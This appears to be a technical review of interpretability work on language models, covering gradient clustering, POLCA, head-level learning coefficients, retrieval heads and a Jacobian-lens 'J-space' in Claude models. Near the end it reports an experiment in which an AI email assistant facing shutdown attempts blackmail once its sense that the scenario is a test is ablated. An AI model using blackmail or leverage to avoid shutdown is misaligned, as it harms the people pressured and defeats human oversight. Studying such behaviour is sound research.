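Both of these methods require a researcher to name the capability first. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to find groups of tokens without doing so. They hypothesized that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, each of which the model either has or hasn't learned. On this hypothesis, the smooth fall in average loss as models grow is the sum of many small drops. This sense of "quantization" is unrelated to compressing weights.

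They looked for these units using gradients. The gradient of a token's loss has one number for each weight in the model, giving how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. If the model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, the same weights should affect both losses in similar ways, so the two gradients should point in similar directions.

Michaud and colleagues used the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They selected 10,000 tokens from the Pile on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the correct token a probability above 90%. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss and rescaled it to length one so that only its direction mattered. They then measured the angle between every pair of gradients and used spectral clustering, a standard algorithm for finding tightly linked groups, to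 divide the tokens into 400 clusters.

Many, but not all, of the clusters made sense. Most consisted of predictions of the same token, and these usually also shared a reason for the prediction. One cluster contained different numbers, each continuing a numbered sequence. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster seemed to involve choosing a noun that had appeared earlier in the story.

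The choice of tokens limits what the clusters can reveal. Michaud and colleagues kept only tokens that the model predicted almost perfectly, because a model that can't predict a token has no mechanism for doing so. This choice is reasonable for ablation too, since performance on these tokens has plenty of room to fall. But it leaves out capabilities that the model has only partly learned. They also excluded tokens that completed a repeat of an earlier three-token sequence, because the method had trouble grouping them. Those tokens overlap heavily with the recall tokens in *Zoology*, so gradient clustering would probably have missed the ability that explained most of the gap between architectures.

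Tokens that require several skills are a more basic problem. Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. Their clustering assumes that every token is monogenic, which they describe as "likely unrealistic". When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of only one, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic.

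Suppose, for example, that a token requires two skills whose gradients are equally large and at right angles. The token's gradient is their sum, and its cosine similarity with each of them is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The token resembles both groups equally, but the algorithm has to assign it to one of them or start a third. A cluster for one skill will therefore miss many of the tokens that need that skill, and a researcher who scores an ablation on that cluster will see only part of the damage.

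Michaud and colleagues also tried the method on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different ones, which supports the basic idea. But the cluster sizes didn't match the subtasks' known frequencies, so the clusters are better suited to suggesting candidate capabilities than to measuring how common those capabilities are.

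### One token's loss along several directions

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, avoid this problem by splitting the loss on each token before grouping anything. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), uses versions of the model saved during training. Between one saved version and the next, the weights move a little and the loss on each token changes. POLCA divides the change in each token's loss among a set of directions in weight space, where each direction is a particular combination of changes to the weights.

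For a token x and a direction b, the share of the change between steps t and t + 1 is approximately

share(x, b) = (b · gradient of x's loss) × (b · change in the weights)

The first factor is how sensitive the loss on x is to movement along b, and the second is how far the model moved along it. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature, which made little difference in practice. Adding up a token's shares over training gives a separate loss curve for each direction. They then cluster the curves one direction at a time, so a token can belong to different groups along different directions.

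They choose the directions in which the average loss curves most sharply at successive points in training, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones. They then discard any direction along which the average loss rose over training, since movement along it was probably just oscillation.

The main test was adding two three-digit numbers. In 457 + 268, the model has to add 4 and 2, plus a 1 carried from the tens, to get the hundreds digit. That digit therefore depends on two skills, addition in the hundreds place and carrying. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves tends to put this digit with other hundreds digits, because the model learns different digit positions at different times. POLCA can also group it with tokens from other positions that involve a carry.

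Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a model with 9 million parameters on this task and tracked 5,000 output tokens. Clustering the ordinary loss curves recovered the digit positions well but not carrying. At most 51.4% of the tokens in any cluster involved a carry, which is close to the share in a random group, since with random digits a carry enters the tens place in 45% of sums and the hundreds place in about half. The highest share in a cluster was 97.3% with POLCA and 79.2% with an older method that divides the loss change among individual weights.

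These percentages are all maxima, and POLCA forms separate clusters for each of up to 50 directions, so it has more opportunities to produce one good cluster than a method that clusters each token once. But chance is unlikely to explain a jump from 51% to 97%. Carrying also showed up along the second of the top two directions, where 90% of the tokens in one cluster involved a carry.

The results on English are harder to judge, because nobody has a list of the skills that each word requires. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and kept 26 directions. For 22 of them, at least one cluster had a simple grammatical description, such as tokens that follow a comma. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers refined these descriptions by hand after looking at the most typical examples. The results show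 that the clusters are often interpretable, but not that they match separate abilities in the model.

POLCA also leaves out many tokens. In the English experiment, movement along a typical direction raised the loss on just over half of the 12,600 tokens, and Kangaslahti and colleagues dropped those tokens before clustering. This makes the remaining groups cleaner, but it hides cases where learning one skill made other predictions worse. Removing the skill might improve those predictions, and when the loss is averaged, those gains could cancel the damage to other predictions.

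If two skills involve different directions, POLCA can separate them even when a model acquires them at the same moment, which learning times alone can't do. It needs frequent saved versions of the model and a lot of computation to find the directions, and so far Kangaslahti and colleagues have tested it only on small models. A direction can involve weights in every layer, so a researcher who wants to ablate components would still have to find out which heads or neurons the skill depends on. POLCA can help with that search by providing a list of tokens, such as those in sums that require a carry, on which to test each component.

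### The loss on code alone

A researcher can also restrict the loss to one kind of text and measure how much a given head matters there. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did this with a measure of how tightly the loss constrains a head's weights. (They are not the group that measured token learning times.)

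The measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies how loss varies around a trained model's weights. Hold all the weights outside one head fixed and let V(t) be the volume of nearby settings of that head's weights that keep the loss within t of its trained value. The refined local learning coefficient is

λ = −log₂(V(t/2) / V(t)), in the limit as t approaches zero

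If halving the permitted rise in loss leaves one eighth of the settings, the coefficient λ is 3. A head whose weights can vary in many ways without affecting the loss has a low coefficient. The coefficient is "refined" because a researcher can choose both the weights and the text. Computing the loss on code alone gives the head's coefficient for code.

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a transformer, so Wang and colleagues estimate λ by changing the head's weights in many small random steps that favour low loss on the chosen text and keep the weights close to their trained values. They average the loss over these steps, subtract the original loss and multiply by a constant. A higher result means that small changes to the head raise the loss on that text more.

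Wang and colleagues applied this to a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, trained on part of the Pile. Heads 1:6 and 1:7, both in the second layer, are induction heads. When a token has appeared before, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of the token that followed it. On general text, the two heads had nearly identical coefficients at the end of training, so you couldn't tell from them that the heads did different jobs. On code from GitHub, 1:6 had a clearly higher coefficient than 1:7.

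They took this as a prediction that 1:6 specialises in patterns common in code, and tested it by ablating each head and looking at the tokens where the loss rose most. For 1:6, these tended to involve punctuation and special characters, and to be more structural than those for 1:7. This agrees with the prediction, but the evidence comes from reading a selection of examples. A stronger test would compare how much removing each head raises the average loss on code and on ordinary prose.

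Disturbing the second-layer heads that mainly memorise common phrases had much less effect on code than disturbing the induction heads. Wang and colleagues had expected this, because code repeats variable names and syntax but contains fewer of the phrases found in prose.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues scored the larger model against predictions generated by a one-layer transformer instead of text written by people. A one-layer model can learn only fairly simple phrase patterns, so the loss was restricted to those patterns. From partway through training, the coefficients of several first-layer heads fell on this data, which suggested that the heads were shifting from simple phrases to another role. Ablations supported this for a few heads. At the end of training, removing head 0:7 mainly hurt the prediction of closing brackets, whereas at step 8,500 the head was involved in a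 different set of phrases. Data that suits a head at one stage of training may therefore miss what the head does later.

A coefficient of this kind is based on small changes to a head's weights, whereas ablation removes the head's output, so the two measure different things. The coefficient also measures complexity more than importance. On general text, Wang and colleagues found low coefficients for heads with simple algorithms, such as induction heads, and high coefficients for heads that memorised many phrases. Deleting the heads with the lowest coefficients first would therefore start with some of the most useful ones. It is safer to compare the same head's coefficients on two kinds of text than to compare dissimilar heads on the same text.

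The theory behind the estimates also assumes that the trained weights sit at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and no true value is known for a transformer to check the estimates against. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than their size. Their result on 1:6 and 1:7 depends only on the order, but it comes from one small model without MLPs.

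Loss on code alone still reflects more than one capability. Code includes comments, familiar keywords and indentation, all of which a model can predict without tracking variables or matching brackets. Even if 2% of the tokens in the code depend on the capability being studied, averaging over the other 98% still dilutes the increase in loss from damaging a component. For bracket matching, Wang and colleagues narrowed the text further to artificial sentences containing parentheses. When they replaced the output of head 1:5 with its average, the loss on those sentences rose sharply.

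## Attention heads that retrieval depends on and other tests miss

A transformer answering a question about a document has to move information from where it appears in the text to the position where the answer begins. Only attention heads move information between positions, and for some tasks a handful of them move most of the information needed. A model that loses these heads can keep nearly all its factual knowledge but fail to use what is in its prompt.

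### How two heads pass on an answer

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, describe a mechanism that needs two heads in different layers. An example MMLU question asks for the central node of an 802.11 wireless network, with the options on separate lines and "Access Point" as option B.

At the newline after each option, a Gather Head attends to the tokens on that line and copies information from them into the newline's vector. That vector then summarises the option, including its letter.

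An Aggregate Head in a later layer acts at the end of the prompt, just after "Answer:". It attends mainly to the four newlines and gives the most weight to the one that belongs to the right option. This adds information from the summary at that newline to the final position and raises the logit for "B".

Lieberum and colleagues described such heads in 2023 in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but only for multiple-choice questions. Bick and colleagues found that the same heads also matter when a model looks up a value in a list. They gave the model a made-up dictionary with entries such as "scallops:84" and asked for the value of one key. The pairs are random, so the model can't rely on stored knowledge.

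### Removing single heads from a pruned model

Bick and colleagues found the heads by cutting down Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. They removed layers one at a time, starting from the end, and after each removal tested the model on MMLU and six benchmarks that they call knowledge-focused, including HellaSwag. The score on those six fell steadily, while the MMLU score stayed about the same until removing one particular layer made it collapse.

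They put that layer back and kept the resulting model, which has about 4 billion parameters and ends at layer 17, counting from zero. Then they removed one layer at a time from this smaller model, restoring each before removing the next. Removing layer 16 or layer 17 caused a large drop in MMLU but barely changed the knowledge tasks. By zeroing individual heads in those two layers, they narrowed the effect down to a Gather Head in layer 16 (L16H22) and an Aggregate Head in layer 17 (L17H24).

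For the final test, they zeroed all the other heads in layers 16 and 17 and left the earlier layers intact:

| Heads kept in layers 16 and 17 | MMLU | Knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| L16H22 and L17H24 | 66.32% | 39.09% |
| L17H24 only | 24.36% | 39.18% |
| L16H22 only | 25.59% | 39.21% |
| Neither | 25.56% | 39.21% |

Removing either head reduces MMLU accuracy to chance, which is 25% with four options. The newlines no longer hold usable summaries without the Gather Head, and the summaries they hold don't reach the final position without the Aggregate Head. This also explains why removing both heads is no worse than removing one.

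The columns differ because the benchmarks are scored differently. On MMLU the model has to produce a letter, so it fails if it can't connect its answer to one. The knowledge tasks are scored by comparing the probabilities of the complete answer texts, without using letters.

Bick and colleagues also tested this mechanism by restricting the Gather Head's attention to the tokens of each option and the Aggregate Head's attention to the tokens that end the options. MMLU accuracy stayed the same, so the heads needed only the connections the mechanism assumes.

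The stable knowledge score is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the six knowledge benchmarks offer two options per question and the others mostly offer four, so guessing would average about 33%. The pruned model's 39% is only 6 points above that, which leaves little room for any damage to show.

Bick and colleagues conclude that MMLU depends more on retrieval than on knowledge, since the pruned model does well on MMLU and badly on the other tasks. This may go too far, because fetching an option's letter doesn't determine which option is right, so the remaining layers must still hold a good deal of knowledge. The model may do badly on the knowledge tasks because cutting the last 14 layers damaged its ability to give sensible probabilities to whole sentences, which those tasks rely on.

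Pruning also removes potential backups. In the full model, another head in layer 17, L17H27, does similar work, and later layers may compensate for a missing head in other ways. The pruned model shows that two heads can be enough for the task, but the full model depends less on either one than the pruned model does.

### The effect in complete models

Bick and colleagues tested the two heads on the dictionary task in the complete Llama-3.1-8B. With 20 pairs in the dictionary, the intact model found the right value 85.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 76% without L16H22 and to 62% without L17H24. These are large drops for removing one head out of 1,024, though the model was still right most of the time. The drop from removing L17H24 grew with the size of the dictionary.

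The result also depends on small details of the prompt. When the prompt ended right after the word "is", removing heads had clear effects with dictionaries of only 20 to 30 pairs. When a space followed "is", similar effects appeared only with much longer dictionaries. Bick and colleagues suspect that the model uses more heads for retrieval when the prompt ends with the space, but they didn't test this explanation.

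They then ranked heads by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the dictionary task, and disabled the top 10, 20 or 30 together. The table shows the results for the 8B model. SWDE tests fact extraction from web pages, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Heads disabled | MMLU | GSM8K | SWDE | BIG-Bench Hard | Knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1% | 27.3% | 90.8% | 45.1% | 68.5% |
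| 10 | 61.9% | 21.7% | 87.3% | 37.7% | 67.1% |
| 20 | 38.1% | 9.4% | 79.5% | 29.2% | 64.8% |
| 30 | 38.7% | 7.8% | 74.0% | 29.0% | 64.4% |

Here the model scored well above chance on the knowledge tasks, so a large drop was possible. Disabling 30 heads removed about 68% of the model's advantage over guessing on MMLU, but only about 12% on the knowledge tasks. GSM8K accuracy fell by 71%. A model solving a GSM8K word problem has to look back repeatedly at the numbers in the question and at its own earlier steps, so it has many chances to retrieve the wrong thing.

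It isn't clear which heads these were. The published ranking for the 8B model lists 50 heads but omits L16H22 and L17H24, even though removing L17H24 lowered the score on the same task by 24 points. No head in the list has a number above 23. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer and Llama-3.2-3B has 24, so the list may belong to a different model. The 3B model's scores show the same pattern, with GSM8K falling from 28.7% to 5.6% and the knowledge tasks from 60.5% to 58.0%.

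A cleaner result comes from Zamba2-7B, a hybrid model in which most layers are state-space layers. These layers compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, and only the few attention layers can access earlier tokens individually. Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads important for MMLU, only at the last position of the prompt, where aggregation happens. The MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on the knowledge tasks stayed at about 70%.

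How much retrieval a question needs can also depend on its format. ARC-Challenge, one of the knowledge benchmarks, has a conversational version in which the model writes its answer. With 20 heads disabled, Llama 8B's accuracy on that version fell from 84.3% to 49.3%. On the regular version, which compares the probabilities of the answer texts, it fell only from 54.9% to 47.3%. Both versions need the same knowledge, so lost knowledge can't explain the difference.

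### Retrieval heads and the copying score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "retrieval head" in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They used needle-in-a-haystack tests, hiding a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asking the model about it. One needle said that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

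As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for copying a token if the input token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same as the token the model produces. The head's score for one test is

retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. They report that under 5% of heads met this threshold in their summary, and 3% to 6% in their detailed results. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied anything.

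They then masked the highest-scoring heads and compared the effect with that of masking the same number of random heads. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect. When only the strongest retrieval heads were masked, a model often recalled part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. When more were masked, it made up an answer.

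Masking random heads can also lower performance, though. *DeCoRe* (2024) reports that it made models worse at answering questions from a supplied text, although the decline was more gradual than with retrieval heads. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), masking random heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered its score on a multilingual multiple-choice benchmark by 10.6 points in German but raised it slightly in English. A single random set can include an important head, so a fair comparison needs several sets.

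The evidence on multiple-choice questions seems to conflict. Wu and colleagues found that masking retrieval heads in Mistral-7B hardly affected its MMLU score when the model answered directly, but lowered it a lot when the model wrote out its reasoning first. They suggest that direct answers come from knowledge stored in the MLPs. Bick and colleagues found that MMLU was among the tasks where scores fell most.

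The two groups used different models, but the copying score may explain much of the conflict. On an MMLU question, an Aggregate Head attends to a newline and helps produce a letter. The score doesn't count this because the attended token differs from the output. It also misses Gather Heads, which act before the model starts to answer. Wu and colleagues may therefore have left in place the heads that MMLU needs.

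The multilingual results fit this explanation. Averaged over five languages, masking the usual retrieval heads lowered accuracy by 3.24 points, about the same as the 3.30 points for random heads. Masking a different group, which *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* calls retrieval-transition heads, lowered it by 11.50 points. So the benchmark depended on particular heads that the usual retrieval score had not identified.

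### Heads that retrieve only some tokens

The copying score is an average over many tokens and texts, so, like average loss, it can hide rare but important behaviour. A head that copies only one needle token in 50 scores 0.02, well below the threshold. Wu and colleagues noticed that many heads responded only to parts of a needle. In Llama-2-7B, just 12 heads were active in every context they tried.

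Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the same copying rule to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied from the needle at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once. Of the heads that copied at either of two neighbouring steps, only about 28% copied at both.

To test whether these heads mattered, Lin and colleagues ran the model twice for every token. They used the first run only to find which heads were copying at that step, then masked those heads in the second. On the needle test, this lowered accuracy much more than masking the same average number of heads chosen from a fixed list of top retrieval heads or at random. When they masked 20 of the active heads at each step, accuracy fell from 100% to zero. Some heads on the fixed list began copying when others were masked, but they couldn't make up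 for the loss.

This comparison somewhat favours the changing set, because its heads are all attending to the right token at that moment, while some heads on a fixed list will be idle. The result is still good evidence that a fixed list leaves out heads that matter for particular tokens. It doesn't show that all 238 heads are important, because Lin and colleagues masked the active heads in groups.

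They also used the heads to choose which parts of a text a model should see when answering questions. Five heads predicted for the current token worked better than five fixed heads in four of five models. Exact answers rose from 39.8% to 45.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the gain was under two points in the other three models that improved. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads did better.

### Scoring what a head writes

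A head can also retrieve information without copying any token. Suppose a text links a person called Yuki to the Eiffel Tower, and the model has to answer "Yuki" to a question about that link. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" but write information that raises the logit for "Yuki", which the copying score does not count.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure what each head writes towards the answer. Their method is called LOCOS. For a head and an input token j, the direct contribution to the answer's logit is

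c_j = a_j × (u · w_j)

Here a_j is the attention the head gives to token j, w_j is the vector it would write if it attended only to that token, and u is the direction in the residual stream that raises the answer's logit. In the paper's illustration, one head gives 0.30 of its attention to "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing that favours "Yuki", so its contribution is about zero. Another head gives only 0.08 of its attention but contributes 1.3.

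The score then compares the needle with the rest of the text:

score = sum of c_j over the needle − (needle length / length of the rest) × sum of c_j over the rest

The subtraction removes heads that promote the answer regardless of which tokens they attend to, perhaps because the answer is a common word. Gema and colleagues average the score over the answer tokens that the model got right.

They tested it on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the relevant sentence need not share any words. To ablate a head, they replaced the vector that controls where it attends with its average. They measured the quality of the answers with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answer. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with 50 of its 1,152 heads ablated:

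| Heads ablated | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Highest copying scores on ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| Highest copying scores on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Highest scores for attention to the needle, compared with the rest | 0.148 |
| Highest LOCOS scores | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, depending on how many were ablated. Across six models from three families, ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered the score to near zero in five models and to about 0.1 in the sixth.

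Measuring what heads write explains only part of the improvement. The method in the fourth row makes the same comparison between needle and text as LOCOS but uses only attention, and it still does much better than the copying score. LOCOS clearly beat this attention-only version in three of the six models and roughly matched it in two. In the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version found heads whose ablation did more damage.

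Testing LOCOS by removing the heads it selects may be circular. It selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them should lower that logit even if they have nothing to do with retrieval. To check this, Gema and colleagues removed the heads with the most negative scores, which also contribute strongly to the answer but mostly from outside the needle. Performance stayed close to its level when random heads were removed, so the source of the contribution matters as well as its size.

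Specificity was measured as the relative drop on NoLiMa minus the relative drop on simple questions that need no retrieval, such as which country Paris is in or what 47 + 23 is. A difference of 1 would mean that the model lost all of its performance on NoLiMa and none on the simple questions. LOCOS reached the highest peak difference in every model. However, the simple questions are short and easy, so a model could lose other abilities and still answer them.

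The heads matter for more than one kind of retrieval. Removing them also lowered scores on ordinary needle tests in five of the six models. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55% to 8%. But in both Gemma models and OLMo-3.1-32B, removing copy-scored heads lowered MuSiQue accuracy more than removing LOCOS heads did. Neither method finds every head that a realistic retrieval task depends on.

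LOCOS would probably miss Gather Heads too, because it measures only what a head adds directly to the answer's logit, whereas a Gather Head prepares information at an earlier position. When Gema and colleagues ranked the heads in Qwen3-8B by a separate causal test, only 2 of the top 10 were also in the LOCOS top 10. They advise treating the LOCOS heads as collectively important, not individually essential.

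Other scoring rules also select different heads. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, chose 87 heads in OLMo-2-7B by how often their strongest attention fell on the needle. Masking them cut accuracy on a needle test from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. When Bayram instead scored attention while the model copied the answer, the new list and the original shared only 47% of their combined heads in OLMo-2 and 22% in Qwen2.5-7B. A large enough group of heads can therefore be necessary for retrieval even when its exact membership depends on the scoring rule.

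A score for finding retrieval heads probably needs to measure both where a head attends and what it writes. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) studied models that retrieve information from images and found that removing heads that met both criteria did the most consistent damage. Removing heads chosen only for what they wrote did hardly more damage than removing random ones.

### The effect on ordinary text

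Wu and colleagues argue that retrieval heads affect factual accuracy but not language ability. In their example, a model with its retrieval heads masked answers the San Francisco question with "go to the beach", which is fluent but wrong. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) gives similar examples of models that, without their retrieval heads, lose track of a name, a required format or their own line of reasoning. Fluent examples suggest that average loss changes little, but they don't measure it.

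Bick and colleagues measured perplexity on LAMBADA, a benchmark that scores only the last word of each passage. The passages were chosen because their last word is hard to guess without the wider context, so the benchmark is closer to a targeted metric than to general text. Disabling 30 heads in Llama 8B raised this perplexity from 3.4 to 7.3, an increase of 0.76 nats per scored word.

A rough calculation shows how much this damage might raise average loss on general text. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text in *Zoology*. If loss rose by 0.76 nats on each of those tokens and didn't change on the rest, average loss would rise by 0.049 nats and perplexity by 5%. By comparison, the same 30 heads account for a 71% fall in GSM8K accuracy. The real increase in loss could be larger, since the heads may help with other tokens, or smaller, since many recall tokens are easier than LAMBADA's. A direct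 test would be to remove the heads from the complete model and measure both its loss on web text and its retrieval accuracy.

The closest evidence comes from *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026), which replaced attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B with state-space components and trained the resulting model to imitate the original. With all 512 heads replaced, the new model matched the original on the knowledge tasks but reached only 49% of the original's average score on retrieval-heavy tasks. Keeping the 10 heads that mattered most for the dictionary task raised this to 95%.

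Two of the five retrieval-heavy tasks account for almost 90% of that gain. Accuracy rose from 27.7% to 71.1% on SWDE and from 13.2% to 99.0% on the dictionary task, which had also been used to choose the heads. MMLU improved only from 39.2% to 42.1%, compared with 46.0% for the original.

Bick and colleagues also report that the 10 heads closed most of the perplexity gap on recall tokens of the kind defined in *Zoology*, the small group of tokens where the two architectures differ most. Because the hybrid had been retrained, its other components could have learned to make up for some of what was missing. They apparently did so on the knowledge tasks, but could not for retrieval.

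## Internal representations needed for unspoken reasoning

Retrieval heads move information that is already in the prompt. Some questions also require a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have 8 legs, with "spider" represented only in its activations. Questions like this are called two-hop questions.

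Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents such concepts along a small set of directions in the residual stream. Removing the strongest of these directions can reduce accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero, but affects predictions on general text much less.

### The Jacobian lens

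Gurnee and colleagues found the directions with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a slight change to the stream at one layer and position affects the stream near the end of the model, at that position and all later ones. For small changes the relationship is linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. They averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 short texts that resemble pretraining data:

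J_ℓ = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at layer ℓ and position t), for all t′ ≥ t

The model's output matrix, W_U, turns the final residual stream into logits, so the product W_U J_ℓ has one row per vocabulary token. Each row is a direction in the residual stream at layer ℓ. Strengthening the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, in an average context, to produce "spider" at that position or later.

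Averaging a representation's effects over many texts separates the concept from its use in one prompt. In the prompt about webs, strengthening the spider representation also raises the probability of "8", because the answer is a number of legs. Few other texts involve counting legs, so averaging removes most of the effect on "8" but keeps the effect on "spider".

To read the lens, a researcher ranks tokens by how strongly the stream points along their directions. In the prompt about webs, "spider" ranks highly in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-hop prompts, similar swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

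About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and together they explain at most 10% of the variance in the stream beyond what random directions explain. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be written as a combination of a few J-lens directions. The J-space affects answers more than its small share of the variance suggests. In another test, they derived a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it redirected 61% of answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, which fell to 6% when they prevented the change from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

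### Ablation on two-hop questions and general text

Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position by subtracting the stream's projection onto each of them. They did this over a band of layers, with light, medium and heavy versions that covered different ranges. They left in place any direction whose token was among the intact model's ten most likely predictions. As a control, they removed random directions over the medium range.

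The experiment removes ten directions that change from position to position, so it tests whether the model depends on whatever is strongest in the J-space at each position, rather than on a fixed component such as a head.

The intact model answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly, and heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to near zero. Gurnee and colleagues also counted how often the ablated model's most likely next token matched the intact model's on text resembling pretraining data. At most positions in this text, the ablation affected the prediction much less than on two-hop questions.

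Accuracy and agreement with the intact model are nearly the same measure here, because the intact model's top answer to a two-hop question is almost always right. An ablated model that gets the answer wrong will therefore almost always disagree with the intact model too. So the contrast comes mainly from which tokens the researchers scored.

Some predictions in the general text did change. Gurnee and colleagues give four examples, each depending on a different fact. The model needed to know what a clinical paper was about, which historical setting a speech belonged to, what country the botanist behind a species name came from, or whether a passage treated an imaging technique as a medical tool or as physics. The passages didn't state these facts next to the token, so the model had to infer them from the context. The directions removed at those positions often belonged to related words. Without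 these directions, the model still wrote fluent text, but its predictions were generic.

These examples were selected, so they don't show how much of the damage on general text is of this kind. If such tokens are rare, averaging over the whole text would dilute the damage to them.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar contrast when they ablated attention heads in the same study. They used the model's weights to find the 1% of heads in the middle layers that best copy J-lens directions from one position to another. Zeroing these heads changed the top prediction at 5% of positions in general text, compared with 2% for random heads from the same layers. They also tested whether the model could name a concept, such as lightning, that they had added to its activations while it read the prompt. Zeroing the selected heads lowered its success rate from 54% to 9%, while zeroing random heads did not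 lower it.

### Fourteen tasks

Gurnee and colleagues then ran the J-space ablation on fourteen tasks and compared the results with those of the intact Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

| Result of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Close to intact Sonnet 4.5, even with heavy ablation | MMLU; finding the odd one out; copying an answer from a passage (SQuAD); classifying sentiment; judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
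| Well below intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions; analogies; decoding a Caesar cipher; translation; summarisation; writing sonnets; trivia questions without options (TriviaQA) |
| Depends on how the model answers | GSM8K, which held up much better with written steps than with direct answers |

GSM8K counts once in the table but as two of the fourteen tasks, one for each way of answering. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model that writes down its intermediate results has less need to hold them in the J-space, because it can read them back from the text.

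They describe the surviving tasks as ones that need only shallow classification, comparison or recall. The trivia result doesn't quite fit this description, since many trivia questions ask for a single fact. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. MMLU also tests factual knowledge, but it supplies the possible answers, and having those answers may matter more than whether a task involves recall.

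In all five tasks where performance held up, the model can choose the answer from a short list or copy it from the prompt. The seven tasks where performance fell the most require it to produce something new. An engineer who tested the ablation only on multiple-choice questions and text classification would conclude that it was nearly harmless.

### The effect of sparing likely tokens

J-lens directions are defined by their effect on what the model writes, so removing one can just stop the model from producing a word. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by not removing the directions for likely next tokens.

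Another of their experiments shows why the precaution is useful. In it, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut it down. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" at every position, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

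Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind questions how to interpret this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He says the ablation may have worked partly by keeping the model from writing those words, which would affect everything it wrote afterwards. He still expects some real effect, because the intact model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

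Sparing the directions of likely tokens makes the two-hop result more convincing. The intact model nearly always ranks the right answer first, so the rule protects the answer's direction at the position where the model has to answer, yet accuracy still collapsed. The protection is imperfect because J-lens directions overlap, and removing the one for "eight" could weaken the one for "8".

The favourable result on general text is partly due to the same rule. The score there measures whether the top prediction stays the same, and the rule excludes from ablation the directions of the tokens most likely to compete with that prediction. Agreement would probably be lower without the rule, and running the ablation with and without it would show by how much.

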